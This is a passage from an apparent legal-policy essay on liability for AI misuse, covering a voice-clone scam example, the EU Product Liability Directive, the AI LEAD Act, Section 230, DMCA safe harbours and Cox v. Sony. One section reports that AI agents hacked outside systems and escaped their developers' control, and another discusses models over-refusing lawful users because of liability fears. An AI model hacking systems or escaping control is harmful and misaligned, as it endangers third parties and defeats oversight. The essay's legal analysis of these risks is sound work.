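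US law generally does not require one person to control another, or to warn of what the other might do, unless the two have a special relationship. In the best-known exception, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A chatbot provider may have the same kind of conversation on its servers, but it has millions of them and no clinical judgement about any. If the Florida court accepts OpenAI's argument about duty, that reasoning would also protect a voice service, which usually knows even less about its customer's plans. A ruling against OpenAI would help scam victims less, because a later defendant could reply that its software encouraged nobody.

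*St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*, which began in New York in January 2026, is closer to a case of pure misuse. Ashley St. Clair sued over sexualised images of her that other people made with the Grok chatbot. The model produced what its users requested, and St. Clair had no part in those requests.

### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. Ramakrishnan says no US state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product. The directive's preamble treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive excludes mere information, such as the text of an e-book, so a claimant would do better to base a claim on the voice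 service's missing consent check than on the words of the script.

Liability under the directive is strict, but the claimant must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, and the preamble extends this to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as misuse by a child or by a machine operator who loses concentration. Fraud is foreseeable, but it is hard to describe as "not unreasonable".

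The directive's treatment of hackers gives the claimant a better argument. Courts must take account of safety-related cybersecurity requirements, so a product can be defective because it is too easy for a wrongdoer to exploit. The analogy is still imperfect, because the hacker attacks the product from outside and injures its owner, while the voice-clone scammer is the customer.

If the claimant proves a defect, a court applying the directive may not reduce the manufacturer's liability because a third party's act, here the criminal's, also contributed to the damage. It may reduce that liability for the victim's own fault. Where several companies are liable for the same damage, each is jointly and severally liable, so a deployer that builds a defective model into its product could owe the whole sum alongside the model provider. As in the earlier calculations, this gives a solvent company the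 full incentive to take care even when the criminal has vanished. The directive does not cover banks, because they supply no defective product.

Liability under the directive also depends on the provider's control over the model, which is greater with an API than with a download. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, that was still within its control. A provider that runs its model on its own computers therefore cannot leave a newly discovered jailbreak unfixed and rely on the state of the model at launch. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also becomes a manufacturer, but this does little for victims when that person is the scammer.

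Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts a voice model is not liable under the directive, but a company that builds it into a paid service is liable as the manufacturer. Software supplied free of charge can still count as commercial. The preamble treats it as commercial if it is supplied in exchange for users' personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. A large company's release of free weights to win customers for its other services is harder to classify.

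#### Which losses count

None of this helps the mother recover her £10,000. The directive compensates individuals for:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself or property used only for professional purposes; and
- the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use professionally.

Money sent to a fraudster is none of these, because it has not been damaged and someone else now has it. Lawyers call this "pure economic loss", and the directive's preamble states that such loss does not by itself give rise to liability under the directive. If the shock of the call left the mother with a diagnosed psychiatric illness, she could claim for the illness and the cost of treating it, but not for the £10,000, which she lost through the deception rather than the illness.

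The list suits other kinds of misuse better. If malware written with a model's help wiped a family's photographs, or if someone used a model to sabotage a heating system and the system exploded, the loss would qualify. If the malware destroyed a company's records, the company would have no claim, because the directive protects only natural persons. For fraud, however, the directive gives the voice service the same incentive as immunity would.

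#### National law

The directive takes effect between private parties through national legislation, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved its implementing bill in December 2025. States have little room to vary the main rules, though they may choose, within limits, whether manufacturers can argue in their defence that nobody could have discovered the defect while they controlled the product. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, unless a later update changes them so much that they count as new.

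The national fault-based laws that the directive leaves in place differ more. French law in principle compensates any loss caused by fault, so a scam victim in France could at least argue that the voice service was careless. German negligence law mainly protects listed interests such as life, health and property, and generally excludes purely financial losses. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help claimants prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The new directive does not bind the UK, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 also covers only death, injury and damage to property.

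### The AI LEAD Act

In the U.S. Senate, the *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937) would fill this gap, because its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury". Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* presents it largely as a response to harm to children, but the bill applies to almost any software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions.

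The bill gives a claimant four grounds for suing a developer:

1. The developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system.
2. It failed to take reasonable care in providing instructions or warnings.
3. The system did not live up to an express warranty.
4. The system was in a defective condition that made it unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner".

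The first two grounds are forms of negligence. The fourth imposes strict liability, and applies even if the developer had no contract with the victim. For a design claim under the first ground, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The text does not repeat that requirement for the fourth ground, so courts would have to decide how a claimant proves a dangerous design under it.

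The mother would have a plausible case. Her loss counts, cloning a relative's voice for a scam is a well-known misuse, and a competitor's consent check is an example of an alternative design. She would still have to trace the clone to the company and persuade a court that the missing check, and not only the scammer's decision, was a proximate cause of her loss. The bill removes one obstacle, but courts have long been reluctant to blame sellers for other people's crimes and could still reject such claims on proximate cause.

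The bill is less clear about the missing scammer. It defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, which includes the scammer. A deployer who intentionally misuses the system is liable as if he were its developer. If the scammer and the voice service both contributed to the harm, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that its own conduct caused. If courts gave more weight to "portion" than to "jointly and severally", the voice service would owe only its own share and the victim would bear the scammer's. The bill is clearer about the reverse case, in which a deployer can be liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach.

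The bill has no open-source exemption, but a developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification". This is a deliberate change that the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate, and that alters the system's purpose or manner of use. If someone strips the safeguards from an open-weight model, its developer would argue that this is a substantial modification. The victim could answer that people do this to every popular open model, so any developer should anticipate it.

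Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would bar developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably, and would let victims and federal and state attorneys general sue. It would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even over earlier harm. Covering earlier harm would compensate more victims, but it could not change precautions that companies had already decided on.

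| | EU directive | AI LEAD Act | Ordinary US negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the victim prove carelessness? | No, but she must prove a defect | Not on the third and fourth grounds | Yes |
| Does money lost to a scam count? | No | Yes | Only in narrow circumstances |
| Who bears the missing scammer's share? | The liable company | Unclear | Depends on the state |
| Are free open weights exempt? | Yes, if supplied outside commercial activity | No | No |

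Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill as "Introduced" on 3 August 2026. A later Senate proposal includes the bill's product-liability provisions and, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, also covers financial harm and adds a duty of care for chatbots. Several other bills in the tracker, including the AI Fraud Accountability Act and the Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act, deal directly with AI impersonation fraud. According to Steptoe's summaries, their main prohibitions apply to the impersonator, whom victims and prosecutors often cannot find.

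### US proposals in autumn 2026

Pressure for developer liability grew after several AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems. Senator Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on such attacks on 30 September 2026. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties pressed for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when the models are misused. Hawley's principle was "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He compared AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, to any other product whose maker pays for reckless work.

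Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the panel as closer to President Trump, who has urged restraint on regulation so the US can compete with China. Law professor Paul Ohm told the senators that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices could already support civil claims. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. He also warned that hacking laws may be hard to apply because they require proof of intent, a standard written with human offenders in mind.

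Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have put forward an AI Agent Accountability Act that would amend the main federal anti-hacking statute. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they had introduced it, though Roll Call still called it upcoming that morning. Accounts of its standard for developers also differ. Roll Call describes liability for "reckless design", which implies that a company knew of a serious risk and ignored it. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, gives a lower threshold that is close to negligence. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

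A recklessness standard places few demands on a company that makes an honest but poor attempt at security, while criminal penalties for negligence could make providers withhold useful security tools. Whichever standard the bill sets, it concerns hacking, so it would not cover a voice-clone scam in which nobody breaks into a computer. Much of the evidence at the hearing also concerned agents that escaped their developers' control, which is malfunction rather than misuse.

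A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes it as a bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers whose agents cause harm.

Florida's attorney general has accused OpenAI of facilitating the Florida State University shooting. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that he wants legislation that would make companies whose chatbots participate in crimes pay heavy fines, compensate victims and accept outside monitoring. Fines need not equal a provable loss or require each victim to sue, so they could deter misuse that damages would not. The law's reach would depend heavily on what counts as participation. A chatbot that coaches a gunman arguably participates in his crime, but it is less obvious that a voice generator participates in a crime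 when it reads out an ordinary-sounding script.

### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability and punitive damages for the most advanced systems. He reasons that developers impose risks on people who never agreed to bear them, and will take too many such risks unless the law makes them pay.

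Weil doubts that negligence law can adequately address the risks of advanced AI. A negligence claim usually depends on whether the company failed to take a specific precaution. If nobody yet knows how to make a powerful system reliably safe, a developer can take every known precaution and still create serious danger. Courts seldom ask whether it was reasonable to build the system at all. He would therefore treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category in US law that includes blasting with explosives and carries strict liability.

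One proposal uses punitive damages to deter disasters too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a flaw has a one in a hundred chance each year of causing a £1m accident, and a one in a million chance of causing a £100bn disaster. The disaster adds £100,000 a year to expected harm, but a developer that it would bankrupt has little reason to count most of that harm. If a court awards £10m in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident occurs, the developer's expected costs rise by £100,000 a year, and it pays the damages while it still has the money.

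The arithmetic is sound, but a court would have to estimate the one-in-a-million figure. US courts would also have to relax their general requirement of malicious or reckless conduct for punitive damages. The argument about catastrophe adds little for ordinary scams, which are frequent and cause losses that providers can afford to cover. Extra damages could instead make up for scam losses that victims cannot trace. If victims can trace only 30% of the losses, awarding about 3.3 times each traced loss would make a strictly liable provider bear the full amount.

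### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan observes that most advocates of strict liability for AI, with the exception of Weil, have not dealt with misuse. In his first example, a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and steal its contents. In his second, a model makes bulk email so efficient that a criminal can send malware to far more computers. Under a fully general rule of strict liability, the developer would be liable in both cases simply because its model made the crime possible. He thinks virtually every court would reject that result.

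The examples are persuasive against the general rule, but less so against strict product liability. Neither the tutor nor the email tool is defective, so the developer should win both cases under the fourth ground of the AI LEAD Act. The voice service has a weaker defence because it left out a safeguard that a competitor provides.

His argument rests mainly on benefits that the developer does not capture, which cause the over-blocking described earlier. He expects this problem to be especially large for a general-purpose model, because so many people besides the developer gain from it. Under negligence, a court can find that offering a capability was reasonable because of the good it does for everyone.

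One old reply is that a business that cannot pay for the damage it does should close, as an English judge argued in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), after sparks from a traction engine set fire to a haystack. Ramakrishnan answers that liability also affects many smaller decisions in businesses that survive. He gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should discuss safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever a user overdoses with the help of that information, it will make the model refuse too many people who need it. A strictly liable developer may also prefer corporate customers to the public, because more users among the public will have mental-health problems. He points to vaccines as a valuable product that liability has probably driven from the market or made scarcer.

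The next premise is that general-purpose models are hard to insure. The developer of a narrow model can anticipate most of the ways people might abuse it, but a general-purpose model has too many uses for that, so an insurer will struggle to set a premium. Ramakrishnan draws an analogy with courts' refusal to impose strict liability on makers of sound components that others build into defective products. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), California's Supreme Court doubted that a manufacturer could insure against the unknown risks of every product that someone might use with its own.

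This premise is stronger for rare disasters than for scams, because insurers can learn the rate and average cost of a common fraud from claims, even if they cannot list every trick in advance. It is also weaker for a company that sells only voice cloning, since everyone in that business knows the main abuse. By Ramakrishnan's own reasoning, then, the objection to stricter liability is stronger for the provider of a general model than for a deployer with one risky product.

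#### The subsidy reply

Economists' established answer to the problem of uncaptured benefits is to keep strict liability and subsidise the beneficial activity. Shavell defended this combination in 2018, and Weil proposed grants, tax credits and prizes for beneficial AI development in a 2024 essay, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Lichtman and Posner favoured the same remedy for internet providers.

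Ramakrishnan first doubts that a government could estimate the benefits of a technology with so many uses. His stronger objection is that a general subsidy would not change how the model responds to a particular request. A user might ask for code that would probably serve a lawful purpose but could injure someone. The developer would receive the subsidy whatever the model did, but would risk damages only if the model supplied the code, so it would still have an incentive to make the model refuse.

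In the earlier over-blocking example, an unconditional grant of £10m would not change the provider's decision to adopt the control. The £4.5m subsidy changed it only because the provider had to keep serving the lawful users to receive the money. Ramakrishnan accepts that a subsidy this precise could work, but he expects no legislature to create one soon and doubts that anyone could administer it well. He argues that until one exists, courts should not impose strict liability on activities whose benefits spread widely.

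Weil's subsidy is thus better suited to influencing whether a developer builds a model at all than which misuse controls it chooses. But developers may over-block under negligence too, because juries make mistakes and a developer may settle a weak claim to avoid the expense of a trial. Ramakrishnan concedes this, but notes that judges can limit the effect by ruling early that the developer owed no duty or was plainly not at fault. Such rulings have also kept crime victims from recovering against sellers. He leaves open how far developers should be liable for misuse, but calls the view that they never should be "doctrinally and normatively indefensible".

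#### Financial losses under negligence

Negligence law also limits claims for purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan notes that these limits might complicate even the tutor case if the novice stole from a bank customer instead of a crypto wallet. He proposes that courts extend the duty of care to cases where a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. If the model does this or clearly malfunctions, he would also let the claimant go before a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

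His main example is an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. The extension would fit that case but probably not the voice clone, since a person who unwittingly reads out a fraudster's script has not committed fraud. Neither reform applies easily to software that works as advertised. The mother would still need a court to recognise a duty to protect strangers from financial crime and to find that the tick-box was careless.

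### The disincentive to investigate risks

Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their models. Society depends heavily on developers for this work because they have the closest access to the models and the most expertise. But a memo recording that testers cloned a stranger's voice in two minutes would help a claimant prove that the company foresaw the misuse, and its date would show how long the company waited to act.

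This extends Arlen's argument about employers, whose monitoring creates evidence of the misconduct it fails to prevent. The effect is strongest where liability depends on what the company actually knew, as it would under a recklessness standard. A standard based on what the company should have known removes some of the advantage of ignorance. The AI LEAD Act goes a little further by including testing and auditing in its definition of design, so careless testing could itself be a ground for liability. Under strict liability, ignorance is no defence, but a damaging test report still helps the claimant prove a defect or trace the cause.

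Rules about evidence can offset part of this. The EU directive lets a court order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has a plausible case, and the court must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. But a company cannot disclose a test it never ran, so the rule does more to prevent concealment than to encourage research. Ramakrishnan believes that no adjustment of tort law can fully solve the problem. He calls for regulation that lets government bodies or independent experts ensure that developers look for risks and reduce them before anyone is hurt.

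## Platform immunity and safe harbours applied to model providers

A victim with a sound claim in negligence or product liability can still lose if a statute protects the company she is suing. The US and the EU created such protections for internet companies between 1996 and 2000, when harmful material on a service nearly always came from one of its users. A model provider's own software composes the output, though at a user's request and from patterns in other people's work. Whether these protections cover model providers depends largely on whether the output counts as the provider's content or someone else's.

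### Section 230

Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. To qualify for this protection, a company must show that it runs an interactive computer service, that the claim would treat it as a publisher or speaker, and that the information came from someone else. The protection applies even if the company has not removed anything or responded to complaints.

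Congress passed Section 230 in response to court rulings that penalised moderation. In 1991 CompuServe escaped liability for a libel on its service because it did not review the content. Prodigy, which did moderate its message boards, lost a similar case in 1995. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said such rulings "created a perverse incentive not to moderate any offensive content". Section 230 removed that incentive by protecting services whether or not they moderate.

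The protection does not cover federal criminal law, intellectual property claims, or content that the service helped to create. The statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as its provider, so a website and its user can both be providers of the same post. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a flat-sharing site had no protection for a questionnaire that made users state their sex and whether they had children, because the questions themselves were allegedly discriminatory. The site kept its protection for a box where users could write whatever they liked.

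Some claims about a service's design also fall outside Section 230. According to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026), Massachusetts's highest court let the state sue over allegedly addictive features of Instagram because the alleged harm came from the platform's design rather than the content on it.

On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on when a company can appeal if a judge rejects its Section 230 defence. Thousands of plaintiffs, including state attorneys general and school districts, accuse Meta and other companies of making social media addictive to children. The trial judge used Section 230 to bar some of their claims and let others proceed. Meta and TikTok tried to appeal at once, which US procedure allows when a defendant has a right not to face trial at all. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 gives no such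 right, only a defence to liability that a company can assert on appeal after the final judgment.

Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, argues that Section 230's main value is that it ends bad cases early, because a website that fears years of litigation will remove lawful posts. He also cites the legal scholar Jeff Kosseff, who says Congress deliberately added the words "No cause of action may be brought" to prevent lawsuits. The Ninth Circuit judges had thought the phrase might be redundant.

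Masnick's concern about over-blocking is reasonable, though his title overstates the change. Trial judges can still dismiss claims at the outset, as the judge in this case partly did, and the ruling removes only the immediate appeal when they refuse. Without that appeal, a small company facing a £2m defence may withdraw a disputed feature that earns £0.5m, even if it is sure to win.

### The copyright safe harbour in Section 512

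Congress dealt with copyright separately, in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Section 512 protects companies that provide internet access, store temporary copies, host users' material or link to it. The procedure for a host is roughly as follows:

1. The host adopts, and reasonably implements, a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts in appropriate circumstances.
2. A copyright owner sends the host a notice that identifies the infringing material.
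3. The host quickly removes the material or blocks access to it.
4. If the user objects, the host normally restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner has gone to court.

The host must also act if it learns of an infringement in some other way, and it must not profit directly from infringement it has the right and ability to control. It does not have to monitor its service. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) explains that courts look for knowledge of specific infringing items, so a general awareness that many uploads infringe does not end the protection. Companies that only provide internet access need a repeat-infringer policy but have no hosted material to take down.

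Section 512's safe harbours fit generative models poorly. The hosting provision covers material stored "at the direction of a user", which could include a public gallery of pictures that users generated and chose to post. But generating a picture does not resemble any of the four protected activities. Removal also achieves less than it does for a host of pirated films, because a model can produce a nearly identical picture a minute after its provider deletes the first. To give a notice any lasting effect, the provider would have to filter later outputs, which Section 512 does not require.

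### The EU hosting exemption

The EU's rule, now in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, covers almost every kind of illegal content, including fraud, libel and copyright infringement. A host is not liable for information it stores at a user's request if it does not know the content is illegal. For damages claims, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it has such knowledge, it must act quickly to remove the content or block access.

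A sufficiently precise notice gives a host knowledge of illegal content if a diligent company could recognise the illegality without detailed legal analysis. Courts can order a host to end an infringement even when it owes no damages. Hosts may also lose their exemption from liability if they take an active role that gives them knowledge of the content or control over it. The EU's Court of Justice said in *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011) that a marketplace does this when it helps sellers optimise or promote their offers.

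Like any safe harbour, Article 6 does not itself entitle a victim to compensation, so even if it does not bar her claim, she still needs a rule of national law that does entitle her to it.

### Whose content is a model's output?

One argument for protecting model providers is that a model produces nothing until a user prompts it. A user who wants a libel or a fraudulent email can describe it so closely that the model does little more than supply the wording. Because the model was trained on other people's text, its output could also be regarded as a rearrangement of that text, much like the short extracts that a search engine displays. Finally, providers without protection might block lawful output to avoid liability.

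The counterargument is that a user who types one line and receives a page did not write the page. The provider trained the model, chose how it should respond and runs the software that selects each word. Under Section 230, a company is a content provider if it is responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the content. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the section, have both said that it does not cover generative AI. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that an AI system that composes poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting and digesting other people's content, but his remark was not a ruling. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked the court to dismiss *Garcia*, so the court did not decide the question there either.

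The provider's position varies with what the model does, as several harder cases illustrate.

A provider has its strongest claim to Section 230 immunity when its model repeats a libellous newspaper paragraph word for word, because another person wrote all of the text and the model's contribution resembles a search extract. The EU exemption fits less well, since the newspaper never asked the provider to store its article. If the complaint is about copyright, Section 230 does not apply.

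When a model accurately summarises a libellous newspaper article, its provider can argue that the libel came from the newspaper and that the rewording added nothing unlawful. That defence fails if the summary adds an accusation that is not in the article.

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a real woman and describes a sexual scene in which she should appear. The user supplies the unlawful idea and the model creates the picture that injures her, so both contribute to what makes the image harmful. The reasoning in *Roommates.com* therefore points against protecting the provider. The provider would reply that a photo editor also creates the pixels and that nobody would sue its maker. That reply is weaker for a model that turns a sentence into a realistic image than for a tool that the user has to guide stroke by stroke.

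When a user runs a downloaded model, the output appears on the user's own computer, and the provider neither stores nor transmits it. Section 512 and the hosting exemption therefore do not cover it, and Section 230 is a poor fit because the provider is not running an online service for that user. The weights are also the provider's own product. A website that hosts weights uploaded by other people has a much stronger claim to protection because, like any other host, it is storing users' files.

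In the voice-clone scam, the scammer wrote the script and uploaded the sample, but the service generated the imitation that deceived the mother. Her complaint would be about the missing consent check, and a court might find that this claim does not treat the service as a publisher, particularly because the scammer made the telephone call. Section 230 would then not protect the service, regardless of who provided the information.

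#### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A German court has decided the question for Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above ordinary search results. In January 2026, searches that combined a publisher's name with the German word for "scam" produced overviews that began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. The overviews linked the publisher to companies it had no connection with. On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I ordered Google not to repeat most of the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

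PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) reports that German courts had previously held search engines liable only once they knew of an obvious infringement. The Munich judges declined to extend that rule to AI Overviews because these present information in Google's own words and under its own headings. The judges gave particular weight to the fact that none of the linked pages contained the central accusations. The publishers therefore could not sue the people who wrote those pages, and a notice rule limited to obvious violations would have left the publishers without an adequate remedy.

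Google argued that users know they should check AI answers. The judges replied that a reader may take a self-contained statement at face value, and that the overviews would have little use if everyone had to verify every link. They also found that Google could have compared the text with its own sources. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the theory of liability new but the falsehood ordinary. Google told The Decoder that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web.

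The ruling is an interim injunction that Google can appeal. The judges did not decide whether a duty to check might arise only after a complaint, because the publishers had already complained in February by letter, by email and through Google's online form. They also rejected two of the publishers' claims, one because the statement was not damaging enough to make Google prove it true, and the other because the statement appeared in neither overview.

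The reasoning applies only partly to misuse. A false overview is a malfunction, because the person searching wanted an accurate answer. When a fraudster requests a scam script, the provider still controls the software and the model still generates the words. But the victim can sue the fraudster, at least in theory, and the provider has made no public statement about her. Classifying the script as the provider's own content would remove a defence, but the victim would still have to establish that the provider owed her a duty.

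### *Cox v. Sony*

The US Supreme Court considered how a safe harbour relates to the liability it protects against in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026. Some subscribers of Cox, an internet provider, shared pirated music, and Sony and other record companies hired MarkMonitor to trace them. IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026) reports that over roughly two years MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying subscribers' IP addresses.

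Cox had a 13-step policy that began with polite warnings and ended with termination. In those two years it closed the accounts of 32 subscribers for repeat infringement, about one for every 5,100 notices. Ochoa points out that Cox cut off hundreds of thousands of subscribers for not paying their bills. Cox maintained that its warnings and suspensions worked, and claimed to have ended 98% of the identified infringement, according to Goodwin's *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* (2026).

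An appeals court had ruled in 2018 that Cox could not use the safe harbour because it had not reasonably implemented a policy for repeat infringers. A jury then found Cox liable and awarded just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, a total of $1bn. On appeal, the Fourth Circuit rejected part of the verdict because Cox charged a flat fee and did not profit directly from piracy. It upheld the finding of contributory infringement (knowingly helping another person to infringe) but ordered a new trial on damages.

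All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this by showing either that the company actively encouraged infringement, as the file-sharing firm Grokster did when it courted former Napster users, or that it tailored the service to infringement, leaving the service with no substantial lawful use. A company is not liable merely because it keeps serving customers it knows are infringing. Cox had discouraged piracy, and internet access has many lawful uses.

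Sony objected that Congress would hardly have protected providers that close repeat infringers' accounts if keeping those accounts open carried no liability. Thomas answered that the safe harbour creates defences and does not impose liability.

#### Justice Sotomayor's objection

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but disagreed with the rule. She would have allowed claims that a company aided and abetted infringement, but she thought the claim against Cox failed because the company could not tell who was using a connection. A notice might identify a family's account, but not which member of the household, or neighbour with the Wi-Fi password, had shared the file.

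She objected that the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence". Congress had offered internet providers protection if they acted against repeat infringers, she argued, but under that rule they "no longer face any realistic probability of secondary liability" whether they act or not. According to Nova Southeastern University's *Supreme Court Sends DMCA Safe Harbor to the Dustbin*, Cox's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the safe harbour would not "do anything at all" under such a rule.

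Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, reply that the safe harbour was never meant to define liability. It gave companies guaranteed minimum protection while courts worked out the rules, and the statute expressly preserves other defences for companies that miss its conditions. They also say that Sotomayor's broader complaint, that a provider could knowingly sell a connection to a self-declared pirate, applies equally to the local power company. This is a good defence of the majority's reading, but it does not answer the point about incentives, because a law can work as written and still give companies no reason to meet its conditions.

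A company will meet a safe harbour's conditions if doing so costs less than qL, where q is the chance that a court would otherwise hold it liable and L is the sum it would have to pay. Suppose a serious repeat-infringer policy costs $3m a year in staff and lost subscriptions. With a 5% yearly chance of a $1bn verdict, the company saves $50m in expected damages by adopting the policy. If *Cox* reduces that chance to 0.1%, adopting the policy saves only $1m, less than it costs, even though the safe harbour's conditions are the same.

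#### After the ruling

Record companies soon dropped similar suits against the internet providers Altice and Verizon. TorrentFreak's *Record Labels Drop Piracy Lawsuits Against Altice and Verizon* puts the potential damages against Altice at more than $1.6bn.

Lawyers disagree about whether hosts can now ignore takedown notices. The Mass Law Blog argues that they can, as long as they do not promote infringement. Ochoa expects hosts to keep complying, because they store the files themselves and may be liable on other grounds that require no intent. Section 512 also protects them from those claims. An early case supports some caution. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes a photographer's suit against X, which he says ignored more than 100 notices. The court let his claims proceed and distinguished Cox as a company that had at least tried to discourage piracy.

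Shira Perlmutter, the head of the US Copyright Office, told senators in May that the decision had left a "hole in the law" (*US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing*). One remedy she raised is a no-fault injunction, which would let a court order a provider to act without finding it at fault (Holland & Knight, 2026). Members of both chambers have since introduced similar bills that would let courts order internet providers to block foreign piracy sites (Law360's *Bipartisan Legislation Floated To Fight Foreign-Website Piracy*). The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) mentions the more direct option of making some of the safe harbour's conditions compulsory.

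*Cox* has already helped AI companies. The New York Times and other news publishers gave up claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to infringement by users, and a judge permanently dismissed those claims in August (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026)). Midjourney, which makes an image generator, argues that *Cox* also defeats a similar claim by film studios. The studios reply that they can still try to prove Midjourney intentionally promoted infringement (Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). *Cox* does not protect a company from claims that it copied works itself.

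A narrower claim against the chipmaker NVIDIA survived an early challenge. Authors allege that its AI toolkit included scripts whose only purpose was to download and prepare a dataset containing pirated books. The court accepted that those scripts, considered separately from the rest of the toolkit, might have no lawful use. Courts could apply the same reasoning to model providers that sell a specialised feature. For example, a tool that only removes clothing from photographs may lack the many lawful uses of a general image generator.

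The decision interprets copyright law, so it does not control a fraud victim's claim in negligence. It would also be a poor precedent there, because a model provider usually knows more than Cox did. Ochoa criticises the majority for treating a continuing service like a product the seller never sees again. A provider that runs its own model can read the requests and link them to an account. This removes much of Sotomayor's doubt about who did what, although the doubt remains for downloaded models.

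### When knowledge ends protection

Section 512 and the EU exemption both depend partly on what the host knows, so a host can sometimes reduce its legal risk by not looking for misuse. Suppose 1,000 scammers have accounts with a voice service, and each will defraud one victim of £10,000. A search of customer accounts would cost £0.5m and flag all 1,000. The service would close 900 in time but hesitate over the other 100 because they might belong to honest narrators, and those 100 scams would succeed.

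| Rule | Cost to the service if it does not search | Cost if it searches |
|---|---|---|
| Liable only for scams it knew about | £0 | £1.5m |
| The same, but knowledge from a good-faith search does not count | £0 | £0.5m |
| Duty to search with care, and liability for all losses if it does not | £10m | £0.5m |

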